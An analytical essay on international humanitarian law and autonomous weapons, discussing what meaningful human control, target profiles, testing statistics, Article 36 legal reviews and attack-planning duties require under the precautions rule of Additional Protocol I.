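The objection is correct, but it applies to few weapons. Jensen would require an autonomous weapon to apply distinction and proportionality, to choose the target that endangers civilians least, and to cancel an attack on evidence from outside or from its own sensors. A munition that simply homes in on radar signals does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so a commander who wants to use it lawfully has to do so before launch, as the ICRC says. The objection therefore matters most for future systems. Software has improved a great deal since 2020, when Jensen accepted that machines lacked human-like judgement, but on the ICRC's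 argument a person would still have to assess even a very capable system before relying on it.

### Whether the judgement can come earlier

Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, wrote in reply to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. They agree that proportionality and precaution require subjective judgements, and in 2013 they thought autonomous weapons unlikely to make such judgements for the foreseeable future. In their view, people who use such weapons still make those judgements, but earlier, so describing the human as "out of the loop" is somewhat misleading.

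Schmitt and Thurnher explain how this might work with a weapon that hunts tanks. A person decides how many civilian casualties the destruction of one tank could justify, and programs that number as a ceiling. They think one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. When the weapon finds a tank, it estimates the casualties and holds its fire if they would exceed the ceiling. Before launch, the commander has to know the ceiling and decide whether it suits the situation. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths at this stage of the war, the commander must not launch a weapon with a fixed ceiling of one. If the ceiling is adjustable, the commander could lower it before launch, or perhaps by radio during the flight.

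This account fits weapons that armies have long used. Some cruise missiles fly up to 2,000 miles, and a gunner cannot call back a shell, so the law can hardly require a new human judgement at the moment of impact.

The comparison is limited, though, because whoever launches the tank hunter chooses only a kind of target and must set the ceiling for tanks that nobody has found yet, whereas a cruise missile's target is a particular building that can be studied beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves note that destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings a greater advantage than destroying one far from the front, and that a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. They expect that software will eventually adjust the ceiling for such variables. The ICRC maintains that instructions issued in advance cannot be sufficient precautions on their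 own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after the instructions are issued.

Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the more time has passed since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the launch generally becomes. For instance, a study of when people in a district go to work or to market can be out of date by the time the weapon strikes.

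This brings them close to the ICRC's insistence on limits, but the standards still differ. The ICRC asks whether every possible strike will be lawful, while Schmitt and Thurnher ask whether a reasonable commander would have launched the weapon. They tolerate more doubt during heavy fighting than in a quiet area. Their standard matches how the law treats other decisions commanders make with incomplete information. The ICRC's stricter wording is easier to justify when the user cannot name any object the weapon will hit.

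### Human control as a feasible precaution

Even without a separate rule requiring human control, both sides can conclude that it is sometimes compulsory. Schmitt and Thurnher call the choice of means the key to the controversy. They argue that Article 57(2)(a)(ii) prohibits a commander from using an autonomous weapon if an available human-controlled one would probably harm fewer civilians, is as likely to succeed, and does not put its operator at significant risk. Similarly, the duty to verify targets requires an attacker to send a surveillance drone before launching an autonomous weapon if the drone could narrow down where the enemy is and sending it is militarily feasible.

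The ICRC applies the same reasoning to weapons that strike too fast for anyone to intervene. The rules may require a slower weapon if using one is feasible and would let a person prevent harm to civilians.

This is the soundest route from precaution to human control because it relies on a duty that nobody in the debate disputes. The amount of human control it requires depends on the alternatives available. An officer with remotely piloted aircraft to spare may have to use them, but may not have to if jamming cuts every radio link. If an autonomous weapon would spare more civilians at no military cost, the same provision favours using it. Schmitt and Thurnher use this point to argue against a ban, which would leave an attacker free to use a less discriminating human-controlled weapon as long as the expected harm was not excessive.

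An attacker without alternatives must still respect the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand or predict to firing blind. It says the user must understand how the sensors work, how darkness or bad weather affects them, and how the weapon reacts when the enemy tries to deceive it. In a simpler case, Schmitt and Thurnher write that it would be unlawful to switch off the sensors that let a weapon tell military from civilian aircraft and then launch it when civilian aircraft might be nearby.

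### An objection that assumes the weapon obeys the law

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than soldiers do. They start from the fact that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier may decline to shoot out of pity, on principle or on a whim. They recall a story of George Orwell's from the Spanish Civil War, made well known by the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers, and did not fire, although the law would have allowed it.

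A weapon that strikes every lawful target it finds removes this possibility. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies would then routinely use all the force the law allows. They also connect the freedom to hold back with the human dignity of both the soldier, who can choose not to attack, and the enemy, who can hope to be spared. They therefore want a human operator to be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement, and would not accept a careful judgement at activation as a substitute.

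None of this rests on the duty of precaution, since Shany and Shereshevsky expressly assume that a weapon could respect distinction, proportionality and precautions without direct human control. Article 57 would not have covered the person Orwell spared, because it protects civilians and that person was an enemy combatant. Shany and Shereshevsky look for a legal basis in human rights law and the Martens clause, an old treaty formula that invokes "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. They admit that a prohibition of autonomous weapons is hard to find in existing law.

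Shany and Shereshevsky also accept two limits to their argument. Weapons that dramatically reduced suffering might outweigh the value of human choice, and weapons that imitated human restraint would weaken the case, though they see few signs that states plan to build any. A harder problem is that much of modern warfare already leaves little room for mercy. An artillery crew that shells a map reference never sees the people it might spare. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that someone in the crew might still refuse to fire, but a commander might also refuse to activate an autonomous weapon. The crew acts shortly before the shell lands, while the commander may act hours before the strike, but this is a difference of degree. The argument also does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, because nobody is aboard a missile to be spared.

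### Four accounts of control

Anyone who accepts that precaution requires some human control still has to say what that control consists of. The best-known answers are awkward to compare because one is a treaty proposal, another a reading of existing law, another a philosophical theory and another a description of how air forces work.

The treaty plan comes from Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* They want human control to prevent unlawful strikes, keep someone accountable, and leave decisions over life to a moral agent. Only the first aim concerns precaution. They reject any single formula for all weapons. They think the Dutch government's approach, which relies on human control when an attack is planned, is too permissive, especially when a weapon looks for targets of opportunity among civilians. They also think equally strict control over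 every weapon would be too restrictive, because it would limit defences against rockets and missiles.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would instead write "if-then" rules. The "if" part of each rule describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part states the human role these require. By default, a person would have to select the target, alone or from a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions. A person would only need to approve the program's choice if planners had already identified the target, or if someone had confirmed that no civilians were present. When the weapon is defending occupied sites and vehicles, a person would only need the power to veto its choice. Loitering, learning and swarming all favour the default because they make the weapon less predictable. The rules would never allow strikes without any human involvement after activation.

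Miller, a US Army lawyer, interprets existing law in *Command Responsibility* by looking at how commanders work. Commanders control force by training their forces, issuing rules of engagement, limiting operations in time and space, and marking places that nobody may attack, rather than by firing every weapon themselves. Miller therefore defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. The weapon's design must let commanders understand its capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces. Commanders must also be able to restrict at least when and where it operates, and to find out why it did something unexpected.

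Miller's main example is a weapon that destroys tanks and mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. The commander confines it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours when civilian traffic is light, and puts up roadblocks. That leaves the attack helicopters free for the towns, where their pilots can better tell enemy forces from civilians. If the commander wants to use the weapon nearer to a town, it also needs a list of places it may not fire on. If it still cannot distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles there, a person has to supervise it or approve its targets.

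Command responsibility is difficult to apply to weapons because it covers subordinates who commit crimes, and weapons do not commit crimes. Miller borrows the commander's duties from the doctrine without treating the weapon as a soldier, which seems legitimate. Of these duties, the duty to investigate fits precaution least naturally because it comes after the harm, but it protects civilians in the next attack.

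In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander would call off a strike because a bus had stopped beside the target, the system must react to the bus. The "system" includes the people and procedures around the machine, so an operator who sees the bus and aborts the strike can satisfy the condition. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

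These conditions also apply to designers, who decide which features of the world the software can react to. They do not require anyone to watch the strike, so a well-designed weapon might satisfy them unattended, while a weapon whose operator presses a button without understanding the screen would fail. The theory is therefore a better test of quality than Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, but it is much harder to apply, because an inspector can check for a veto button more easily than for responsiveness to moral reasons.

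The description of practice comes from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, whom Jensen quotes at length. Ekelhof imagines an F-16 pilot on the way to bomb an enemy position. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target, and the details are already in the aircraft's computer. Bad weather hides the ground, so the pilot has to rely on superiors, on the computer that suggests when to release the bomb and on the bomb's guidance. The pilot never gathers intelligence or analyses the law, yet few people would call the attack uncontrolled. Ekelhof concludes that armed forces distribute control over the whole targeting process, and that a debate about the last person to touch the weapon overlooks most of that process.

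### A ship's missile-defence gun

Suppose a warship in open water switches its close-in gun to automatic mode because the captain expects a missile attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a person with veto power, and they name the American Phalanx as a suitable exception to their default. Under Miller's model, the captain knows from tests and training how the gun behaves, decides when automatic mode is on, and can have the records examined if the gun fires at the wrong target. The area is small because the gun's range is short.

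The tracking condition holds if the gun reacts to the differences that matter to the crew, above all the difference between a missile and a friendly or civilian aircraft. Speed and altitude usually reveal those differences. The tracing condition leads to the captain, and also to the engineers who set the speed threshold, if they understood what it would let through. Ekelhof would look at the rules of engagement, the air traffic picture the ship receives and the order to switch modes. None of the four accounts gives a reason to forbid the gun.

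They do explain the result differently, and the veto is the weakest explanation. A missile may leave the crew only seconds to use it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes an override even less likely. Most of the control lies in the captain's decision about when and where to use automatic mode. That decision becomes much harder to defend if the ship enters a strait under a busy air route, even though the veto is unchanged. Miller and Ekelhof describe this better than a scale of human involvement at the moment of firing does.

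### A loitering munition over a town

Suppose the munition from the earlier radar example circles over a town for two hours and dives onto any mobile air-defence radar it detects. The radar is a military objective by nature, so the target profile may be quite reliable. But the profile does not cover the radar's surroundings. The enemy may have parked the radar in a field or beside a block of flats, and the flats may be empty or full.

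Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow this use. The default applies because the munition would loiter among civilians. A person must therefore select the radar, not just have a veto, and the munition may fly only in a mode that waits for that choice.

Miller's answer depends on test results. If the munition often mistakes other objects for radars, or cannot take account of who is nearby, the commander has to keep it out of the town or put a person in charge of each strike. The commander must also decide in advance what the munition should do when jamming cuts the link. If the mission is lawful only under supervision, the munition has to stop attacking when that happens. But if tests showed that the munition was exceptionally reliable, and the commander could exclude the crowded districts, Miller's model might allow it to fly unsupervised.

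The tracking condition fails if the munition dives at the radar regardless of the people around it, because the commander would treat those people as a reason to wait. A working video link and an alert operator could fix this. The tracing condition can fail less obviously, because it requires at least one person, however many take part, to know both the town and how often the software errs. The engineer knows the error rate but nothing about the town, and the commander, who knows the town, may have read only a brochure about the software.

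Distributed control looks weakest with the loitering munition. In Ekelhof's example, the pilot did not examine the target, but the targeting cell did. With the loitering munition, the cell can approve a type of target and mark an area on a map, but it cannot validate a radar that nobody has located. Although the process has as many stages as before, nobody at any stage considers the specific radar in the street where it stands. Ekelhof is right that the last person in the chain need not exercise control, but someone must, and here that requires either better intelligence before launch or a person who looks before the strike.

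### The common minimum and the remaining disagreement

Lawyers on both sides accept that a person must decide to use the weapon, and must have good reason to expect its strikes to be lawful in the place where it will operate. That requires knowing how the weapon performed in tests. Jensen relies chiefly on rigorous legal review for this, but also expects commanders to use such systems with constant care. Miller and the ICRC add limits on time and area. Schmitt and Thurnher come close to requiring these limits when they warn that a launch becomes less reasonable as time passes. Jensen does not list them, but without them a commander could hardly judge what a present-day weapon will do.

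The sources disagree about how much human control is needed after a weapon is activated. Amoroso and Tamburrini would always keep a person involved, while the ICRC would accept a self-disabling mechanism where nobody can intervene. Miller thinks the answer depends on the circumstances, and Schmitt and Thurnher see no general requirement. The deeper disagreement is about whether a machine could ever take over the legal judgement. Jensen thinks it could, Schmitt and Thurnher leave room for it if artificial intelligence changes radically, and the ICRC rules it out however well the machine performs.

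The best reading of Article 57 is that a person must judge whether the attack is lawful by the time the weapon is activated, and that the use must be narrow enough for the person to judge. The attacker must also keep a means of stopping the weapon whenever this is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians. A person must select each target if no lesser form of control would let the attacker verify targets and assess the harm, as will often be true over a town. Current law does not require this in other cases, so a general rule that people must always select the target would need a new treaty.

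## Designing, testing and reviewing the weapon

A commander who judges an attack when activating the weapon relies on what other people learned about it, often years earlier. The commander can stop the weapon later only if someone built in a way to do so. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, concludes that efforts to ensure compliance with the law must shift from the battlefield to the earlier period when a state develops and buys the weapon.

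### Corn's argument

Corn, a former US Army lawyer, compares an autonomous weapon to a soldier, who also acts on judgement that no superior fully controls. An army trains its recruits, and their unit commanders keep shaping them through exercises, orders and discipline. A commander cannot shape a weapon's software in these ways. Corn likens the weapon to a replacement soldier sent straight from basic training into combat, except that the soldier would at least pick up the unit's habits.

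Before fielding such a weapon, a state should therefore define exactly what the weapon is for, as officers do when they give a unit its "task and purpose". It should also set national standards of legal compliance that every autonomous weapon must meet, and have each weapon reviewed by lawyers who understand the technology. Corn would extend command responsibility to procurement officials as well.

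Corn wants autonomous weapons held to a higher standard than soldiers, partly because leadership cannot make up for a weapon's weaknesses, and partly because engineers can find faults in software more reliably than anyone can find them in a person. The second reason is less convincing now. As Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, developers often cannot explain why a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, behaves as it does.

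The point about leadership holds, but Corn's examples show that commanders keep more influence than the comparison with a raw recruit suggests. Neither an anti-personnel mine nor the Phalanx gun can tell a soldier from a civilian, yet only the mine has caused widespread alarm, because armed forces use the two weapons in different places. Commanders choose those places, and they need an honest description of the weapon's limits to choose well.

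### From purpose to target profile

Suppose the army in the earlier radar example is ordering its loitering munition. Suppressing enemy air defences is one of the purposes Corn suggests, but it could cover launchers and command posts as well as radars, so somebody has to narrow it. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), advises states to do this before they invite bids, and to make the requirements explicit, testable and fit to go into a contract, because safeguards may be hard to add later. Instead of requiring that "the munition shall distinguish military from civilian vehicles", which is not testable, the army could require that it strike fewer than one in a thousand civilian trucks of listed types, at night and in rain.

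The army could define the radar by the frequency and rhythm of its pulses. But an airport radar might match a loosely drawn profile, and the munition would lose its target whenever the enemy crew switched the radar off. A profile based on the radar's shape works even when the radar is off, but it may also match a crane lorry. If the munition must detect both the pulses and the shape before it strikes, it will make fewer wrong strikes but miss more radars.

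How narrowly the designer defines the target profile determines how much a commander can later do to verify targets. A commander can check the area for the few civilian objects that might match a narrow profile, but checking helps little with a broad one unless the area has no civilian traffic. The ICRC wants a new treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks, because the signs that the enemy is using a truck or a hotel are too varied for a standard profile. Existing law contains no such rule, but a designer who follows this recommendation spares the commander the hardest problems of verification.

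The profile also affects the duty to choose, from several similar targets, the one whose attack would least endanger civilians. A commander can fulfil this duty more easily if the munition can be set to exclude certain map squares or types of radar. If the designer left out that option, the commander can only move the whole search area.

### Sensors and training data

A seeker that only receives radar pulses cannot detect a family living next to the radar, so people must estimate the civilian harm before launch. They also need another source, such as a drone overhead, to learn that they should cancel the attack. A camera might show the family, though not through fog or smoke. The ICRC draws a parallel with guided bombs. Whoever drops one needs to know whether satellite signals or a laser steer it, because the enemy can fake the signals and block the laser with smoke. Commanders will know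 the comparable weaknesses of an autonomous weapon only if its designers measured and recorded how each sensor performs in the dark, in bad weather and against countermeasures.

Training data also limit a weapon that recognises targets through machine learning. Buchan warns that these data may be incomplete, biased or synthetic (artificially generated), and that the weapon may then behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose most of the radar pictures come from desert exercises and most of the truck pictures from European roads. The software may learn to treat sand as a sign of a radar, and nobody may notice until it mistakes a water tanker in a desert for one. Such a fault is hard to find in advance, partly because, as Goussac and Boulanin note, these systems often need very large datasets.

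A commander can restrict the weapon to terrain like that in its training data only if the developers recorded where the data came from. Even then, the enemy may trick the software. Buchan describes attacks in which someone alters a school bus's appearance so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Developers can include known tricks in the training data, but not those that nobody has tried yet.

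### Setting the threshold for a strike

Recognition software commonly gives each object a score for how well it fits the target profile, and the weapon strikes when the score passes a threshold. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the object is a radar only if the designers have compared scores with outcomes, and only for objects like those they used in the comparison.

Suppose an area holds 10 enemy radars and 1,000 civilian trucks, and the army sends enough munitions to examine and strike all of them. With a low threshold, the software recognises nine radars but also mistakes 1% of the trucks for radars, so the munitions hit nine radars and about ten trucks. With a higher threshold, it recognises seven radars and mistakes 0.1% of the trucks, or about one. If the enemy then withdraws all but one of the radars, munitions using the higher threshold hit an average of 0.7 radars and still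 hit about one truck.

No single threshold suits every attack, because the share of wrong strikes depends on what else is in the area. If the threshold is fixed, the commander can only decide whether to use the weapon. A better design offers several settings, each with a measured error rate, and a minimum that users cannot lower. The commander can then choose a stricter setting near a town, as a precaution in the choice of means and methods.

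Engineers should not set the minimum alone, because it reflects how many wrong strikes the state will risk for a given number of right ones. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish the error rates and confidence thresholds they will accept from suppliers, but propose no figures.

### Building in a way to intervene

A means of recall helps users cancel an unlawful attack only if it works fast enough. The ICRC wants users to be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", and designers can calculate what that requires. Suppose a munition attacking a radar alerts its operator as it begins a ten-second dive. The alert takes two seconds to arrive, the operator needs seven to look at the picture and decide, and the abort signal takes two to travel back. The signal therefore arrives after eleven seconds, one second too late. The designers could make the munition circle for another half-minute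 before it dives, but the radar crew might use that time to shoot it down or drive away.

The design of the operator's screen matters as much as the design of the firing control. An operator who sees only the word "radar" and a score has nothing to check them against. With a live picture of the target and its surroundings, the operator might notice a bus. If designers also make the system record what the sensors detected and which software version was running, investigators can later find out why a munition struck the wrong object.

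The ICRC wants weapons that users cannot stop to have both a self-destruct mechanism and a backup, so that they deactivate once they no longer serve the purpose of the launch. Earlier treaties have imposed similar design rules. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

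The ICRC does not consider such features enough by themselves to satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions, but they affect the choice of weapon. An attacker who has two models may have to use the one that can be deactivated quickly, and an army that bought only the other model will not have this precaution available when war begins. However, a radio link for recalling a weapon may give hackers access to it, and Buchan warns that they could reprogram a weapon to attack civilians.

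### What a clean test result proves

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software meets its specification. Goussac and Boulanin report that these proofs are hard to apply to machine learning, so testers rely mainly on simulations and operational trials, which give only a partial picture of how a system may fail.

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the munition strikes a civilian truck when it encounters one. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a wrong strike is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

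(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. The munition may be much better than that, but one that strikes one truck in a hundred would still complete 300 trials without striking any about one time in twenty. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the army needs 3,000 clean trials. A single wrong strike in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

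The trials must also be independent. If the testers have ten trucks and drive each one past the munition 30 times, they may learn little more than they would from ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after ten clean trials is about 26%. Engineers also cannot correct the software after a failure, repeat the same trials and count the clean run as fresh evidence, because they have fitted the software to those trials.

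Even a bound from properly run trials can fail in field conditions that the trials didn't cover. Suppose all 300 trials took place in daylight, and a tenth of the trucks the munition encounters in the war are driving at night. The trials support an upper bound of about 1% on the daytime error rate, but the rate at night could be anything up to 100%. The best bound they support for all traffic is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. If most drivers travel at night because they fear drones, the trials support almost no useful bound.

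Testers can repeat the trials for each combination of conditions. Day and night, dry weather and rain, and open country and town make eight combinations, so a 1% bound for each requires 2,400 clean trials. Every further condition with two values doubles the number. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but the bound then applies to the simulated world, and someone has to show that the real sensors behave the same way.

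Work published in 2025 and 2026 describes kinds of failure more than particular incidents. Goussac and Boulanin point to unpredictable behaviour in complex systems, performance under attack, and systems that keep adapting after testing. When one of these systems fails, its opacity can keep engineers from finding the cause. Buchan adds that a weapon may distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in trials, but if nobody can explain why, its record may owe more to luck than to sound design. Goussac and Boulanin give no test results for any named weapon, so their report cannot show how common the failures they describe are.

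### Buying fast and testing independently

Many armies want to buy artificial intelligence faster than thorough testing allows. Ukraine, whose remote-controlled drones are vulnerable to Russian jamming, has done the most to speed up purchases among the three states that Goussac and Boulanin examine. Its military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products on Brave1, a state platform. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public.

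The United States announced its Replicator programme in August 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Pentagon policy still requires "realistic" operational testing and senior officials' approval for autonomous weapons, and Goussac and Boulanin could find no public explanation of how these requirements fit the shorter schedule. Britain now allows at most three years for a digital programme. It intends to field a minimum version early and improve it in use, so the version in the field may differ more and more from the one the testers examined.

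Goussac and Boulanin argue that states can use these reforms to make procurement more responsible as well as faster. States should ask whether they need the system, keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently, and settle who is responsible for each decision. They can use the contract to specify what the supplier must deliver and prove, to require the documents that a legal review needs, and to allow reassessment as the software changes. SIPRI presented these findings to the Geneva expert group in March 2026, at a briefing listed by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office.

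The argument is persuasive about contracts, since a supplier who knows the acceptable error rate from the start wastes less time on the wrong design. It is less persuasive about speed, because cooperation does not reduce the 3,000 independent trials needed. Goussac and Boulanin also acknowledge the risk that close cooperation may let industry shape the military's requirements.

Independent testing is the most important recommendation for precaution, because commanders cannot rerun the trials themselves. In November 2025 the British defence ministry launched a pilot with the company Advai, called the AI Model Arena, to measure models against the ministry's own benchmarks. This makes suppliers easier to compare, but a good score is evidence only of how a model performs under the conditions in the benchmark.

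### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Unlike most of the Protocol, this rule applies in peacetime. The state may decide who carries out the review, and according to Buchan it may choose a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, provided they have the necessary legal expertise. But a commander in the field will rarely have the technical knowledge to review a complex autonomous weapon or be able to question its engineers.

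A state that buys a weapon must review it itself and cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's. Sellers' claims sometimes prove untrue, and the buyer may combine the weapon with equipment that the seller never considered. Britain reviews a weapon even when another country's forces already use it.

The review covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law, and it examines more than the explosive part of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that the review of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor that forms part of it. Buchan would also include decision-support systems that help to select targets, such as Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups for human analysts to check. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so what counts as part of a weapon system matters more there.

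Reviewers assess the weapon's "normal or expected" use and need not consider every possible misuse. A rifle does not fail review because someone could shoot prisoners with it. If the expected use of the radar munition is half an hour over open country, a favourable review would not authorise flying it over a town. A state should not describe a narrow use to obtain approval if its army plans a wider one, because the wider use is then the expected one.

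The ICRC adds that a reviewer must be able to understand and predict how the weapon will operate. Buchan writes that if the technical experts cannot show that the weapon is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer may have to restrict it to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If these limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the state cannot lawfully field the weapon.

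### Modifications and retraining

A modification that alters the weapon's function or effects calls for a new review. The ICRC applies this to machine learning that changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. Buchan similarly asks whether the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require a new review, but turning software that defends a state's own networks into software that pursues an enemy on the enemy's networks does. In Buchan's view, a new review is also required when the state's legal obligations change.

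Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, although Buchan does not think the law requires continuous review. Buchan's view seems right as a reading of the word "new", but retraining makes a material change hard to recognise. Engineers who retrain the software with pictures of one new radar may unintentionally change how it treats trucks. The 300 clean trials tested the previous version, so none of them count towards the new one.

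A workable rule would be to test every retrained version and repeat the legal review if the weapon's target profile, expected use or measured error rates have changed significantly. Nobody can do this for a weapon that retrains itself in flight. Designers can avoid this problem by freezing the software before launch and using the sensor data to train the next version.

### How few states conduct reviews

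Article 36 binds about 175 states, but Buchan reports that fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. That figure comes from a 2019 article. SIPRI (2017) found that only a "very limited number" had a formal review mechanism, and its compendium covered the procedures of only seven European states, New Zealand and the United States. The true number of states that review weapons may be higher, because governments tend to keep reviews secret. Corn suggests that many states bought their weapons from a few producers and perhaps assumed that those producers had checked them.

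Among states outside the Protocol, only the United States and Israel are known to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel praises reviews but does not accept that customary law requires them. Buchan derives a narrower duty than Article 36 from the general obligation to respect and ensure respect for international humanitarian law. This duty would require a review before a state fields a weapon, but not during study and development, when changing the design is cheapest.

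Some governments have begun to compare how they conduct legal reviews. At a meeting Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, officials presented their national practices, according to the meeting's report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Such exchanges are voluntary. If a state conducts no review, its commanders will receive the weapon without the legal conditions a review could set on its use.

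### Telling users what the weapon cannot do

A designer cannot know who will be standing beside a radar three years later or how much destroying it will then matter, so one might object that this work comes too early. Buchan accepts that judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on the circumstances and that commanders are usually best placed to make them.

One reply draws on Corn's comparison of autonomous weapons with soldiers. No training covers every situation in combat, yet armies lawfully send soldiers to fight. They also try to avoid sending a unit trained for intense fighting on a peacekeeping mission. Similarly, if designers define a weapon's purpose, test it for that purpose and describe the conditions in which it works, commanders can compare those conditions with the ones they face and tell where they should not use it.

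The reply succeeds only if commanders can recognise those conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist, because a commander can see the weather and limit the speed. A warning to avoid scenes that differ from the training data would be useless to someone who has never seen the data. The objection therefore still largely applies to weapons with broad purposes, whose failures follow no pattern that a user could observe.

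The unit using the weapon also has to be told the limits found in testing. Australian reviewers can approve a weapon as generally lawful subject to "employment considerations", and Buchan recommends building such conditions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Details are easily lost. A test report that records 40 trials in rain without a failure supports an upper bound of only about 7% on the failure rate in rain, but a brochure may just call the weapon "all-weather".

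A useful data sheet for the radar munition would report no wrong strikes in 300 daytime encounters with civilian trucks in dry, open country, and give the 1% bound beside that result. It would state that nobody tested the munition at night, in rain or in towns, that its sensors do not detect people, and that an abort signal must leave the operator's console at least two seconds before impact. It would also name the software version, so that the unit knows after an update that the figures may no longer apply.

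## Planning and authorising an attack

Suppose the army in the radar example now has its loitering munitions and an accurate data sheet. Tonight a commander wants to use them against air-defence radars in a rural district, but nobody knows exactly where the radars are. The commander must decide whether these munitions are the right weapon, what they may strike, where, for how long and how many times, whether to warn anyone, and who may launch them. Most of the duties that govern these choices apply to "attacks", so how they apply depends on when the attack begins and how much of the night's operation counts as one attack.

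### When an attack begins and how many there are

The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. If six munitions strike six vehicles, the army has made six attacks, all of which began when the operator activated the munitions. Oddly, this means nobody can say at activation how many attacks have begun.

Boulanin and colleagues describe two other ways to determine when an attack begins. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon is activated and starts comparing what it senses with its target profiles, when it identifies something as a possible target, or when it selects that thing for a strike. The other is to look for the act that triggers the attack. The 1996 protocol on mines seems to take this approach, because it defines indiscriminate use in terms of the "placement" of a mine. For an autonomous weapon,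 the closest equivalent is activation. The comparison is weaker if an operator activates a munition at an airfield and it starts searching only when it reaches a district an hour away.

*Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a United States working paper for the Geneva expert group, offers a rival view. It suggests that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. This view suits defensive weapons. If a ship's gun stays in automatic mode for a week and nothing approaches, it would be strange to say the ship has been attacking for a week. But if the attack starts only when the weapon finds a target, the duties tied to attacks seem to begin after the last human act. The United States avoids much of this difficulty by asking commanders to assess the risk to civilians "from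 the activation of the weapon".

It is also unsettled when an attack ends. If an attack lasts as long as someone is in direct danger, it ends when the weapon shuts down, runs out of ammunition or stops searching. Sending munitions a new target profile while they are in flight may start a new attack, which would presumably need a new legal assessment, but resuming a suspended attack may not count as starting a new one.

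Whether several strikes count as one attack affects the proportionality assessment. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that military advantage must be judged from the attack as a whole rather than from isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes, as long as the whole is a finite event with defined limits. If the munitions are clearing a path for aircraft that will bomb the enemy's air-defence system the same night, the commander may judge each radar strike in light of that larger attack. If they are used against any radars they detect over a month, the advantage of each strike must be judged separately. A commander who counts the advantage of the whole night's attack should also count all the risk it poses to civilians.

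For planning, it is safest to treat the weapon's activation as the start of the attack. Whichever view states eventually adopt on when an attack begins, activation is the last moment at which the commander is certain to have any influence.

### Assessing every possible strike in advance

If all the attacks begin at activation, the commander must be satisfied by then that every strike the munitions might make would be lawful. In practice, the commander must list everything in the district that could match the target profile, check that each item would remain a lawful target throughout the mission, and consider what might be near it.

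The ICRC gives two examples of unlawful activation. In one, a user uses a weapon against enemy troop carriers although civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the other, the user does not know whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. The ICRC considers both attacks indiscriminate, the second even if the weapon happened to hit only troop carriers.

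The ICRC's phrase "any and all possible strikes" is sensibly read to mean that the plan must deal with every kind of strike a careful commander would foresee. A literal reading would rule out every weapon that ever errs, and the ICRC itself limits the assessment to "reasonably foreseeable" changes and asks for predictions with "a reasonable degree of certainty".

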